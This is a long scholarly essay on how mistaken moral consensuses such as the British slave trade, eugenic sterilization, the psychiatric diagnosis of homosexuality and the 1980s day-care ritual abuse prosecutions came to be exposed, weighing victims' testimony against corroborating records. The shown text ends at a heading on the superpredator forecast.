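# What exposed mistaken moral consensuses, and how AI changes those signals

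## Mistaken moral consensuses and the signals against them

A moral consensus is broad agreement among the public, professionals and officials that a practice is right or that a moral alarm is justified. Some consensuses end in a reversal, when most of the people who upheld them, or their successors, reject them in belief, law or practice. For well over a century, British merchants shipped enslaved Africans across the Atlantic with Parliament's encouragement. In the twentieth century, American states and Sweden sterilized people whom doctors classed as unfit to have children. Later generations judged both practices to be terrible mistakes.

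Scholars disagree about what exposes or ends a mistaken moral consensus. Some credit the victims who spoke up. Others point to death rates, lawsuits or newspaper investigations. Still others think practices mostly fade because their believers die or something better comes along. The disagreement matters in practice because AI systems now draft, summarize, select and translate a growing share of what people read and write, which could help some kinds of evidence reach the people who need it and make other kinds harder to find.

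### Signals, channels and three stages

A signal is evidence that a consensus is mistaken, such as a complaint, a death rate or an internal memo. A channel, such as a court or a newspaper, is a route by which signals reach people who can act on them. One signal can travel through several channels. For example, a memo may reach a judge through a lawsuit and the public through a reporter in the courtroom.

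A signal is available once it exists, heard once people with influence accept it, and acted on once the practice changes because of it. Suppose that a boarding school punishes pupils by locking them overnight in an unheated room, and that parents, teachers and school inspectors all believe this builds character. In 1950 a pupil writes to the inspectors that a boy lost two toes to frostbite, and a clerk files the letter. The signal is now available. In 1962 a new inspector finds the letter, checks it against the school infirmary's register and convinces her superiors, so the signal has been heard. In 1967 the education board bans the punishment because of her report, so the signal has been acted on. The lag, meaning the number of years between two stages, was twelve years from available to heard and five from heard to acted on. The register provided corroboration, which is support for testimony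 from an independent source. If the school had instead stopped in 1967 because central heating left it without a cold room, the practice would have ended without anyone acting on the letter.

Real signals fail at the same points. *Victims of eugenic sterilisation in Utah* opens with a teenage girl who told her local religious leader in 1928 that a relative had repeatedly raped her. He did not believe her. The state hospital admitted her, diagnosed her as a "moron" and sterilized her. The religious leader conceded only after her release that another relative had probably been exploiting her. Forty-five years later, a teenage boy in a Utah institution objected violently to his planned sterilization because he wanted children, but he gave up when he saw how little he could do.

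### The cases

The examples below recur throughout. The dates mark roughly when each consensus was in force.

| Consensus | Place | Rough dates | What people believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slave trade | Britain and its Atlantic colonies | 1640s to 1807 | The trade was lawful, and the wealth of Britain and its sugar colonies depended on it |
| Eugenic sterilization | United States | 1907 to 1970s | The "unfit" were outbreeding the "fit" and would pass on their defects |
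| Eugenic sterilization | Sweden | 1935 to mid-1970s | Doctors could rightly decide that some people should not have children |
| Lobotomy | United States, Europe and elsewhere | Mid-1930s to 1960s | Cutting connections in the brain's frontal lobes relieved severe mental illness at an acceptable cost |
| Homosexuality as a mental illness | United States and many other countries | Late 1800s to 1970s | Attraction to one's own sex was a disorder for doctors to treat |
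| Day-care ritual abuse prosecutions | United States | Early 1980s to early 1990s | Groups of carers were abusing children in secret rituals, and the children's answers to investigators proved it |
| The "superpredator" forecast | United States | Mid-1990s to about 2000 | A generation of remorseless, violent teenagers was about to drive crime sharply up |
| Liberal opioid prescribing | United States | 1990s to early 2010s | Opioids seldom addicted patients who took them for pain, and doctors were wrongly withholding them |

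These opinions were mainstream. British ships carried about 3.4 million Africans across the Atlantic between 1640 and 1807, and some 450,000 of them died on the crossing, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *The history of the transatlantic slave trade*. Black History Month's *Parliament and the British Slave Trade* recounts that Parliament passed dozens of Acts to encourage, regulate and monitor the trade.

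Eugenics, the project of improving a population by controlling who has children, had wide support among American academics before the First World War. Indiana passed the first sterilization law in 1907. American states sterilized 18,552 people classed as insane between 1907 and 1940, half of them in California, according to *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* *Medical genetics and genomic medicine in the United States of America* describes how Harry Laughlin of the Eugenics Record Office, a research centre in New York State, drafted a model law because early statutes had legal flaws, how Virginia followed it closely in 1924, and how the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's version in 1927. In Sweden, other parties and the Lutheran church backed the governing party's 1934 sterilization law. Doctors there sterilized an estimated 63,000 people, about 90 percent of them women, according to the Eugenics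 Archive. Eugenic ideas crossed borders easily, but they did not always win enough agreement to become law. *Our values and our historical understanding of psychiatrists* notes that a sterilization bill failed in the British Parliament in 1931.

The day-care prosecutions and the superpredator forecast differ from the other cases in the table because people overestimated a grave harm rather than overlooking or excusing one. A signal against the consensus therefore had to show that something had not happened or was not about to happen.

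People can agree that a practice is acceptable without thinking it good, and can even have a bad conscience about it. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown points out in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that nearly every moral and religious tradition had called slavery contrary to nature in some form. In the 1770s American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery and the British blamed American planters, which would make little sense if neither side saw anything to be blamed for. People found justifications, for instance that the enslaved were captives of a just war whom slavery had spared from death, and otherwise took slavery to be how the world works. They agreed only that the trade was acceptable.

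### Six channels

Victims give testimony by telling others how a practice harmed them. Outcome statistics, such as counts of deaths, relapses or crimes, let people compare a practice's results with what its defenders promised. Courts test claims under oath. In discovery, a stage of a lawsuit, each side can compel the other to answer questions and hand over documents that nobody would have volunteered. Journalists find, check and publish what institutions would rather keep quiet. Generational turnover changes a population's average opinion through cohort replacement, as older people die and younger people enter the population, even if nobody changes their mind. A substitute is a technology or arrangement that serves the same purpose as a practice and so makes the practice easier to give up.

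Advocates of testimony, statistics, courts and journalism hold that these channels expose moral errors. Turnover and substitutes may end a practice without exposing an error, since people can stop doing something without ever deciding that they were wrong to do it.

How much exposure can explain depends on how much people already knew. Brown's central claim is that people who act on their values are the exception. When eighteenth-century Britons learned what happened on slave ships, many were horrified and then did nothing. If that was the usual pattern, public ignorance was not the main reason such wrongs continued.

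Others defend the opposite view, that people in the past really were ignorant. A post at Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, argues that anyone who thinks slave traders knew slavery was wrong must explain how they could do something they recognized as so awful. The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Does moral ignorance excuse?*, argues that the plausible explanations leave the wrongdoers blameless, or leave people today without the standing to blame them. This section sets blame aside, but each case in the table still raises the question of whether a signal gave people new information or made it harder to ignore what they already knew. Brown thinks the campaign against the slave trade mostly did the latter, by making visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about".

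### The trouble with hindsight

Calling a consensus mistaken is a judgment made later. UK Parliament's *What happened next* asks why the slave trade, if it was wrong or un-Christian in 1807, was not so in 1707. One answer is that it was wrong all along and people were slow to see it, or slow to care. A sceptic can reply that British values changed, and that calling the trade wrong merely reports the new ones. A reversal may even change the standards people use to weigh moral arguments, in which case it will look like progress to those who come after, whatever its merits.

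The passage of time does not improve moral judgment by itself either. A writer at The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, observes that the transatlantic slave trade, the Holocaust and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao were new evils in their day, made possible by new capacities and ideologies. The writer recommends looking back fifty years at a time to count how many errors were old ones returning and how many were new. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in the essay excerpted in The Root's *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?*, says it can also be hard to tell a reform movement like abolition from one like Prohibition, the American campaign to ban alcohol, while both are under way. But he proposes some signs that a practice is heading for condemnation. The first, according to Oxfam's *What will future generations condemn us for?*, is that people have already heard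 the arguments against it, as they had with slavery for centuries.

The problem is less severe where a consensus rested on factual claims, because people can judge those without first settling whose values are better. The superpredator forecast could be checked against later crime rates. Liberal opioid prescribing relied on a belief about how often patients become addicted, and eugenics relied on a crude theory of heredity. Support for the slave trade and the classification of homosexuality as an illness depended more on values, though both also involved factual claims about economies, races and minds.

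Some of these judgments are still disputed. A minority of scholars think that real abuse lay behind some of the day-care cases. Many pain specialists would say that doctors had indeed been leaving patients in needless pain, and that the mistake was the scale of opioid prescribing and the assurances about addiction.

People disagree even more about the present. *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term future, lists what people with different moral outlooks would consider a catastrophe today. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, over a hundred times the number of homicides. Cosmopolitans point to millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, environmentalists to the destruction of ecosystems, and many religious believers to a world that follows the wrong faith or none. These groups cannot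 all be right about what the great error is, and a future historian's list of our mistakes will depend on which outlook the historian inherits.

### Errors that nobody caught

The table's second defect is that it includes only errors that somebody eventually recognized. More careful moral judgment would not fix this. Suppose a country held twenty mistaken consensuses over a century and corrected eight. The other twelve still look like common sense, even to a historian. A historian who works from the recognized errors therefore sees only the eight that were corrected, and may conclude that the country's courts and newspapers correct every mistaken consensus.

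So known cases can show which signals came early or late among the errors people caught, but not what share of errors people catch. The sample is probably skewed toward victims who can write letters and hire lawyers, because they leave records and infants and animals do not. It may also miss practices that died out because a cheaper method replaced them, since nobody had to condemn them. A fair test of any channel would have to count its false alarms, which are complaints and exposés against practices that were sound.

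There are reasons to think that some mistaken moral consensuses remain undetected. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that every society, including today's Western ones, is probably committing a serious wrong without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as wrongdoing that is serious (closer to death or slavery than to insult), large in scale, and the responsibility of many members of society. He assumes that there are moral facts and that a whole society can be sincerely wrong about them.

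His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society had huge moral blind spots while thinking well of itself. The Romans were proud of having given up human sacrifice, which was real progress, but they still crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. If present values are the right ones, his generation is the first to find them obvious, and he thinks it naive to assume such luck. He admits that he is no historian and that his view of past wrongdoers as sincere is largely an impression. Brown's account of uneasy consciences suggests that some of them were less sincere than Williams supposes, though that hardly improves their societies' record.

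The second argument needs no history. Williams lists ways to go badly wrong: about who has moral standing, what harms people, how to weigh one person's claims against another's, how to punish, what the rich owe the poor, what the living owe their successors. Suppose there are fifteen such questions, that the answers are independent of one another, and that a society is 95 percent confident of having avoided catastrophe on each. The chance that it has avoided catastrophe on all of them is

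0.95^15 ≈ 0.46,

which leaves a 54 percent chance of at least one catastrophic error. Williams considers this conservative. A full list would be longer, some items deserve more than 5 percent, and some errors exclude each other: a country cannot be punishing the same criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen errors excluded one another, the chance of at least one would rise to 75 percent.

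The independence assumption can fail in the other direction too. If a single bias lay behind all fifteen errors, so that either all of them were real or none were, the chance would be just 5 percent. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, and its exact value deserves little weight. Williams also allows for a "genuine blind spot", a wrong nobody has yet thought to raise, which no list could include.

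Williams doubts that a society can guard against each possible moral catastrophe separately, because nobody knows which practice is the catastrophe. He recommends two general preparations. One is to recognize errors sooner, through faster intellectual progress and a public debate in which good ideas win out. The other is to be able to change course quickly, by keeping resources in reserve and avoiding laws that are hard to undo.

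In *Are we in the midst of an ongoing moral catastrophe?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2019), the philosopher John Danaher accepts Williams's diagnosis but disputes his remedies. He argues that if moral uncertainty is as deep as Williams says, it applies to the remedies too. A freer market in moral ideas will spread error faster if people are biased towards certain errors. A society that can reform itself quickly can also follow a revolutionary into disaster, which is why constitution-writers made some rules hard to change. If instead a few moral truths are certain enough to guide reform, Danaher thinks they would support more cautious reforms than the ones Williams has in mind.

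Williams partly concedes this objection when he says that extreme measures taken for the sake of progress might themselves need reversing one day. The objection doesn't change his estimate of the danger, but it is a reason not to treat speed as good in itself. The day-care prosecutions and the superpredator scare are difficult cases for Williams because in both, officials who believed they had recognized a grave wrong moved quickly to stop it, and their speed added to the damage.

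## The view that victims' testimony exposes the error

People harmed by a practice usually know things about it that its defenders do not. On one view, a mistaken consensus lasts because nobody with influence listens to these people, and it ends once they become impossible to ignore. Most of the theory behind this view comes from the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson, Philip Kitcher and Miranda Fricker.

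In Examining Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, a podcast episode about how Americans came to reject slavery, Anderson argues that people with the power to force moral rules on others end up with rules that favour themselves, often without noticing. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that the enslaved were happier than Northern wage workers, and many of them believed it. Debate did little to change their minds, because they could answer every argument and then go on as before. Anderson finds better evidence in what people did, since enslaved people kept escaping to the North and free workers did not move south to become slaves.

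Anderson counts such acts as contention, along with petitions, boycotts and strikes. Contention is complaint backed by behaviour that stops the powerful from carrying on as usual. She thinks it has to come from below, because sympathetic outsiders have biases of their own. The eighteenth-century French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated the rights of the enslaved, yet he proposed to free them over several decades, to spare the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes. He also believed that the law violated women's rights, but he wanted those restored at once.

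Anderson also answers the sceptic who says that a reversal only looks like progress to those who come after it. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes judging the process by which a society changed its mind instead of the result. Doctors trust a drug trial more when neither they nor the patients know who received the placebo, because blinding removes a known bias. A moral belief likewise deserves more trust if the people it disadvantages had a real chance to contest it. Her example in *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) comes from Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, where freed people fought over the terms of their work after emancipation and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' principles would have given them.

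Kitcher wants moral progress to become "less chancy and less bloody". *A method for moral progress* (Kitcher 2022) distinguishes two obstacles to it. In a problem of exclusion, the oppressed complain and others ignore them. In a problem of false consciousness, the oppressed have absorbed their society's judgment of them, so they do not protest. The obvious remedy for exclusion is to listen, and Kitcher describes an ideal conversation among everyone affected, in which all are well informed and sympathetic to one another. Listening cannot solve the problem of false consciousness. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) quotes his description of the extreme case, in which the whole community agrees that certain ideals are not for certain people and nobody complains. Kitcher therefore wants societies to review such restrictions periodically, even if no one has objected.

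Kitcher's critics doubt that conversation produces moral progress. Kellogg (2022), in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"*, quotes a commentator who thinks that much moral progress has been a history of dominated people eventually seizing some power. Kellogg notes that the suffragists were not invited to converse. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everybody and requiring the participants to be virtuous. Anderson's account avoids both problems, since contention requires neither an invitation nor a sympathetic audience.

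In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) uses the title phrase for cases in which prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. The loss of credibility is sometimes large enough that the hearer doesn't believe a claim they would otherwise have believed, though prejudice rarely makes people reject an obvious truth outright. Her main example comes from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, stands trial for raping a white woman. His lawyer shows that the woman's attacker led with the left fist and that Robinson's left arm is disabled. The white jurors convict him anyway, and on Fricker's reading they sincerely think he is guilty.

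Fricker's rule is that hearers must match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. She does not say they should believe everyone who claims to be a victim. In Robinson's trial, the jury believed a woman who falsely claimed to be one.

### From private harm to recognized claim

The history of sexual harassment in the United States, which Fricker also discusses in her book, shows how a private harm becomes a claim that others recognize. In 1974 Carmita Wood left an office job at Cornell University because, she said, a senior scientist kept groping her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she could only say that she had left for personal reasons, and the state turned her down. Wood then talked to a group of women on campus, and one after another told a similar story, which each had taken for her own bad luck. They decided to hold a public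 meeting, realized they had no name for its subject, and settled on "sexual harassment". In 1986 the Supreme Court accepted that sexual harassment could be unlawful discrimination.

The sequence can fail at any step. A person may not see the harm as a wrong, or may lack the words to explain it. In *Think Interview* (Fricker and Law), Fricker calls the second problem hermeneutical injustice and traces it to some groups having little influence on the concepts that everyone shares. A person who has the words may be too frightened to use them. Hearers may discount what she says. They may also never think to ask her, which Fricker calls pre-emptive testimonial injustice. Hearers who believe her may still do nothing, and most of Anderson's argument concerns this last step.

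### Witnesses against the slave trade

Enslaved people had resisted for as long as slavery had existed. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, reports Brown's view that slaves in many civilizations attacked slavery from time to time, but that there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against it before the British one in the late eighteenth century. So resistance alone was not enough. Masters also tried to stop it from spreading. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* describes executions after a 1790 rebellion in Surinam that were designed to deter both revolt and offences such as learning to read. Almost all of the victims of slavery were also an ocean away from the Parliament that could have helped them.

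Olaudah Equiano published his *Interesting Narrative* in London in 1789. In it he describes being kidnapped as a child from what is now Nigeria, crossing the Atlantic in the hold of a slave ship, and buying his freedom in 1766. He sold the book on speaking tours around Britain and Ireland, and it went through nine editions in his lifetime. It gave readers an account of the crossing by someone who had made it as a captive, which the debate over the slave trade had mostly lacked.

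Equiano's opponents saw that the book depended on his credibility. In 1792 two London newspapers alleged that he came from the Caribbean and had never seen Africa. He answered in later editions with letters from people who remembered him arriving in England as a boy who spoke no English. In the 1990s the literary scholar Vincent Carretta found a baptismal record and a naval muster roll that both give his birthplace as Carolina. Some historians conclude that Equiano based his African chapters on other people's memories, and others think that he or a clerk had reasons to record a false birthplace. This would be a serious problem if the case against the slave trade had rested on him alone.

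It did not, largely because of Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's most energetic organizer according to Gresham College's *How to Place Slavery into British Identity*. From 1787 he rode from port to port, interviewing sailors and ships' surgeons and collecting instruments used on board, such as shackles, thumbscrews and a device for forcing open the mouths of captives who refused to eat. Many potential witnesses avoided him because they depended on the merchants for their next job. He took the trade's public defences one at a time and looked for someone who had seen otherwise.

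Some defenders of the slave trade argued that Africans sold as slaves were prisoners of war or convicts. Clarkson heard of a sailor who had gone upriver with African traders and could say how they got their captives. He didn't know the man's name, so he boarded naval ships in one harbour after another until he found him in Plymouth. The sailor, Isaac Parker, told a Commons committee that he had joined armed men in canoes who hid by day and seized villagers at night. His account matched Equiano's story of kidnapping. Parker had no connection with Equiano and little to gain by speaking.

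Defenders of the trade also argued that it trained seamen for the Royal Navy. Clarkson had better evidence against this than witnesses. Merchant captains had to keep muster rolls recording which of their crew died, deserted or came home, and anyone patient enough could copy them out in the ports. In the Commons in 1791 William Wilberforce, the campaign's leader in Parliament, used figures drawn from these rolls. Of 12,263 men on 350 slave ships, 2,643 were lost in about twelve months. Of 7,640 men on 462 ships that sailed directly to the West Indies and back, 118 were lost in about seven months. Adjusted for time, slave-ship crews died at roughly eight times the rate. The slave merchants could hardly dismiss these figures as abolitionist propaganda, because their own captains had kept the records.

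The rolls, however, counted British sailors and not the Africans below deck, who were the reason for the campaign. The Commons committee heard surgeons, captains and seamen but never called Equiano, who was in London and willing to speak. This is close to what Fricker calls pre-emptive injustice. Victims' testimony helped to win over the public, but the evidence Parliament found hardest to dismiss came from people its members already believed and concerned people they already cared about.

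Even then, the Commons rejected Wilberforce's 1791 motion by 163 votes to 88, and Parliament did not abolish the slave trade for another sixteen years. Some historians attribute both the delay and the eventual abolition to the economics of the sugar colonies. Brown gives more weight to politics. He argues that the American Revolution and its aftermath made it possible for a small group of Britons to campaign against the slave trade. Clarkson's 1808 history of the movement presented abolition as a triumph of evidence, but Gresham College's lecture on British identity warns that he and his colleagues were master propagandists who began shaping that history almost as soon as the Act had passed.

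John Newton captained slave ships before he became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". He was deeply religious but, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, had no scruples about the trade until the abolitionist movement began to challenge it. He did not go to sea after 1754, and he published his recollections in 1788. Newton already knew what happened on a slave ship, so on this point his case supports Anderson more than it supports the idea that victims reveal unknown facts.

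### Psychiatry and its patients

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual in 1952. Psychiatrists met gay men and women as patients, or in prisons and military hospitals. The people they met were unhappy, often desperately so, which seemed to support the diagnosis, but they were not a representative sample. A gay man who felt well had no reason to see a psychiatrist, and if he said publicly that he was well, a psychiatrist could treat the denial as another symptom.

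Evelyn Hooker, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a way around this. A former student, who was gay, had introduced her to his friends and told her it was her scientific duty to study people like them. She recruited thirty homosexual men who were not in therapy, many through the Mattachine Society, an early gay rights group. She matched each of them with a heterosexual man of similar age, education and intelligence. Each man took three projective tests, in which a person says what he sees in an inkblot or makes up a story about a picture. Hooker removed everything that identified the men and gave the results to experts in the tests, who rated each man's psychological adjustment on a five-point scale.

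The ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The experts placed about two-thirds of the men in each group at average adjustment or better. When they then tried to pick out the homosexual man in each matched pair from the inkblot results, they did no better than chance. Hooker published the study in 1957. It had only sixty subjects, all male volunteers, and psychologists today put much less trust in projective tests. But clinicians of the time relied on these tests, and the claim at issue was sweeping. If homosexuality was in itself a disorder, well-adjusted homosexual men should have been very hard to find.

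Hardly anything changed for more than a decade, partly because many gay people themselves accepted the diagnosis or thought it wiser to leave the matter to doctors. This is a very clear example of Kitcher's false consciousness. Frank Kameny, an astronomer whom the federal government had fired for being gay, spent years arguing against this attitude inside the movement. In 1965 the Mattachine Society of Washington adopted his position that, without valid evidence to the contrary, homosexuality was not a sickness.

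In 1970 activists disrupted the Association's annual meeting in San Francisco, and in 1971 Kameny seized a microphone at the next one. The organizers then gave them a place on the programme. At the 1972 meeting in Dallas, Kameny and the activist Barbara Gittings shared a panel with a man in a rubber mask, a wig and an oversized tuxedo, who spoke through a microphone that distorted his voice. The programme called him Dr. H. Anonymous. He said that he was a homosexual and a psychiatrist, and that many others at the convention were too, in secret. The speaker was John Fryer, who had already lost one post because a supervisor found out that he was gay. He did not publicly identify himself until 1994.

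Fryer's testimony was powerful because psychiatrists could not dismiss it as easily as a patient's. To do so, they had to maintain that homosexuality ruined a person's judgment, even though they had referred patients to homosexual colleagues without noticing anything wrong. Anderson (2014), in *Interview by Simon Cushing*, explains the later change in public opinion in much the same way: people came out to relatives, neighbours and workmates who already trusted them. The interview also includes an example of how harmful silence could be. While deciding a case on gay rights, Supreme Court Justice Lewis Powell told a trusted clerk, who was gay but had never told him, that he did not know any gay people.

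Robert Spitzer, a psychiatrist on the committee responsible for the manual, met the activists and then concluded that a condition should count as a mental disorder only if it regularly caused distress or generally impaired a person's ability to function. The men Hooker had studied did not meet that definition. In December 1973 the Association's trustees voted to remove homosexuality from the list, and in 1974 the members upheld the decision in a referendum by 5,854 votes to 3,810. The reversal was incomplete, because the manual kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their orientation, and some form of it lasted until 1987.

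The protests made psychiatrists look at evidence that already existed. Hooker's study, the best of that evidence, was sixteen years old when the trustees voted, and it had not changed the diagnosis on its own. Opponents complained that the Association had surrendered science to a pressure group, and a referendum is an odd way to settle a medical question. Their complaint would have been fair if the protesters had had no such evidence to point to.

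### When people believed the children

In the day-care cases, listening to apparent victims produced the error. In 1983 a mother in Manhattan Beach, California, told the police that a teacher at the McMartin Preschool had molested her young son. The police sent about two hundred families a letter that named the suspect and asked parents to question their children. Specialists then interviewed several hundred current and former pupils. Over the following months, children described animal sacrifices, secret tunnels and satanic ceremonies. The national press spread the story, and similar cases followed in other towns. Prosecutors charged seven people but had won no convictions by the time the last trial ended in 1990.

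The adults who believed these accounts had a decent motive. Doctors, courts and families had dismissed children's reports of sexual abuse for generations, and by the early 1980s many professionals were determined not to repeat that mistake. Parents from the McMartin case founded a group called Believe the Children. Anderson, who accepts that social movements can go wrong, suggests asking whether a movement speaks truth to power. This movement would have passed that test, because few people have less power than a four-year-old. The accused, many of them low-paid women, were equally powerless, but it took years for many people to notice.

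The National Center on Child Abuse and Neglect, a federal agency, eventually paid for a study of whether allegations of ritual child abuse were true. For the study, *Characteristics and Sources of Allegations of Ritualistic Child Abuse*, Goodman, Qin and colleagues sent postcards to more than 40,000 psychologists, psychiatrists, social workers, prosecutors, police departments and social service agencies. They received valid answers from 6,910 clinicians and 4,655 agencies. According to the Deseret News, the respondents reported 12,264 accusations of ritual abuse. The researchers found no clear corroboration in any of them of the typical allegation, that a well-organized satanic cult had molested and murdered children over generations.

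Goodman and colleagues did find some lone abusers or couples who had used satanic trappings, often to frighten a child into silence. In one case, a man and a woman had taken two victims into the desert and scared them with animal bones, and a court convicted the pair. The researchers also asked about abuse connected with ordinary religion, such as parents who beat a child to drive out the devil or refused medical care. The evidence in those cases was often overwhelming. They concluded that many more children suffer abuse "in the name of God than in the name of Satan".

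Most sexual abuse leaves no physical trace, so a survey that found none would prove little. But a third of the ritual cases from adult patients involved acts as extreme as cannibalism, and more than a quarter involved breeding babies for sacrifice. If even a few of these accounts had been accurate, somebody should have found remains or a missing person. The evidence clinicians offered included scars of unknown origin, a patient's fear of satanic symbols and, in one case, "only patient's disclosure via hypnotherapy".

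Only about a third of the clinicians and a fifth of the agencies replied to the survey, and those with a case to report may have been more likely to respond. But that bias would have made any existing evidence of cults more likely to appear in the results.

The total of 12,264 is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a very small group of clinicians claimed scores of cases each and accounted for most of the reports. Most clinicians had never seen a ritual case, and most of those who had seen any relevant case had seen only one or two. Accusations that pass through the same few therapists are not independent pieces of evidence. Nearly all the respondents still believed their clients. Among the cases that involved recovered memories, the kind over which some former patients later sued their therapists, clinicians' belief in the ritual elements was related to how many bizarre features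 a story had and how early in life the abuse supposedly began, but not to the evidence for those elements.

People who believed the children had one argument that deserved an answer, which was that a preschooler could not have got such a story unless it had happened. Goodman and colleagues tested part of this by interviewing children of various ages about the devil, heaven, horror films and religious symbols. Even some three-year-olds knew that the devil kills people, but none of the children showed any knowledge of satanic sexual abuse. The researchers concluded that children were unlikely to invent such accounts on their own. So either the accounts were true or adults had supplied the missing parts.

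*More than suggestion* (1998) shows how easily adults could have led children to make false accusations. Researchers took interviewing techniques from the McMartin transcripts and tried them on preschool children who had recently met a visitor in their classroom. The techniques added social pressure and rewards to suggestive questions about things the visitor had not done. The interviewer might say that other children had already told, praise a child for an accusation, or show disappointment at a denial. The thirty children who were asked suggestive questions alone made false accusations 17 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the thirty-six interviewed with the McMartin techniques. The accusations were mild compared with those in the real cases, but the interviews were also far shorter and gentler, and there were no frightened parents waiting outside.

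The interviewers at McMartin could not have known this result. The prosecutions prompted the research, which might have prevented them had it been done earlier. According to a brief in *New Jersey v. Michaels*, another day-care case, excerpted by Famous Trials (1994), psychologists had until a few years before the brief mostly studied the effect of a single misleading question about a neutral and often uninteresting event.

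Jurors could not have relied on how a story sounded, either. In *The nature of children's true and false narratives*, Bruck, Ceci and Hembrooke used repeated suggestive interviews to get preschoolers to talk about both real and fictional events. The false accounts contained more spontaneous detail and more aggression than the true ones, so an adult who took vividness for a sign of truth would have tended to believe the wrong stories. The false accounts also changed more between tellings, but a jury that hears a child once cannot notice that.

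The McMartin case refutes the slogan on the parents' banner, but not Fricker's rule. The investigators broke that rule by giving testimony too much credibility, just as the jury in Maycomb County broke it by giving testimony too little. In Fricker's account, excess credibility is not testimonial injustice because it does not normally wrong the speaker. That seems right about the speaker, but in a criminal trial excess credibility harms the defendant, and a theory built around wronged speakers can easily leave him out. One could also say that the children's real testimony went unheard, since many McMartin pupils said at first that nothing had happened, and the interviewers kept asking.

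Ross Cheit, a political scientist at Brown University, thinks the correction has itself become an error. For *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (2014), he spent years reading the trial records of day-care cases. He argues that writers have treated very different cases as a single story of mass hysteria, and that juries in some of them had good reason to convict, such as medical findings or statements that children made before any specialist had interviewed them. One of his main examples is the Country Walk case in Florida, where a jury convicted the owner of a home day-care business in 1985. A laboratory test had found gonorrhoea in the throat of his young son. Critics reply that the test could mistake harmless bacteria for gonorrhoea and that interviewers had pressed the children hard. Cheit does not defend the McMartin prosecution as a whole.

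His argument is compatible with the Goodman survey, which had separate questions about evidence for abuse and evidence for ritual because a case could contain real abuse and an imaginary cult. It is harder to reconcile with the conclusion, drawn from McMartin, that young children's accusations are worthless. Goodman and colleagues also worried that every incredible story that collapses makes it harder for the next child, who may be telling the truth, to be believed.

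### Which testimony proved reliable

The day-care interviews differed from the testimony that held up mainly in how people obtained it, rather than in the witnesses' ages. *Recent research on children's testimony about experienced and witnessed events* (2016) reports that when young children describe an event in their own words, they say less than adults do but are generally quite accurate and seldom make things up. Their accounts become less reliable when an adult who already has an answer in mind tries to fill the gaps. Saywitz, Lyon and Goodman (2017), in *When Interviewing Children*, say that thirty years of research have brought the field close to agreement on the basic strategies for interviewing children. Unprompted accounts therefore deserve more weight than prompted ones, and a child's first account usually deserves more weight than one given after many interviews.

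This cannot be the only test, because the abolitionists would have failed it. Clarkson was a partisan who sought particular evidence and presumably let his witnesses know what he hoped to hear. His case survived because his sources were independent. A sailor in Plymouth, a former slave in London and a clerk filling in a muster roll in Liverpool could not have influenced each other's accounts. Members of Parliament who supported the trade also cross-examined the witnesses who appeared. The McMartin children, by contrast, shared a school, a set of interviewers and parents who talked to one another, so their agreement was very weak evidence.

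Corroboration did the most to settle doubts in all these cases. The muster rolls supported the sailors, and Hooker's blind ratings supported the gay men who said that they were well. Nobody found bodies or tunnels to support the stories of ritual murder. But believing only corroborated testimony would have been a mistake. Among the religion-related cases in the Goodman survey, accusations of sexual abuse by priests and other religious professionals were the most likely to rest on the client's word alone, and some clinicians were sceptical about them. From 2002, courts and reporters forced the Catholic Church to disclose files it had held all along, which confirmed that priests had abused children on a large scale and that bishops had known.

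How much evidence people should demand for a claim depends on what they are about to do in response. The psychiatrist Judith Herman told the Deseret News that a therapist who hears an extreme claim should neither dismiss it nor pretend to know the real story. That is reasonable advice for a therapist, who can wait. A prosecutor deciding whether to seek someone's imprisonment needs much more evidence.

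Some victims cannot testify, however willing others are to listen. The captives who died on British slave ships left no narratives. A lobotomy could take away the patient's ability to object to it, or even the wish to. The superpredator forecast harmed boys who could not disprove it by testifying, since a twelve-year-old cannot testify that he will not commit a murder at eighteen. Infants, animals and people not yet born cannot organize a boycott, which is a problem for Anderson's claim that correction has to come from below. Legislatures have nonetheless passed laws against cruelty to children and to animals, so outsiders can sometimes act even when the victims cannot contest their treatment. But outsiders can also be wrong, as the McMartin interviewers were, and victims who cannot speak cannot correct them.

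Some victims were able to speak but did not know what had been done to them. In 1928, a year after the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law in the case of Carrie Buck, doctors at the same state institution sterilized her younger sister, Doris. They told her they were removing her appendix. She married and spent years hoping for a child. She did not learn the truth until about half a century later, after the institution's director had gone through its old records.

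## The view that outcome statistics expose the error

Doris Buck learned of her sterilization only because the institution had kept records. Another view of how mistaken consensuses end is that records like these expose the error. Most such consensuses rest partly on a factual claim, such as that a drug is safe or that a group of people is dangerous, and if the claim is false, somebody can find out by counting outcomes.

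Counting has advantages over testimony. A prejudiced jury or a persistent interviewer cannot change the number of death certificates, and the count does not depend on whether anyone liked the people who died. A count can also include victims who cannot speak, as the muster rolls included dead sailors. And it can show that a predicted harm did not happen. By 2002, for example, anyone could look up how many eighteen-year-olds the police had arrested for murder.

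### How the forecast reached 270,000

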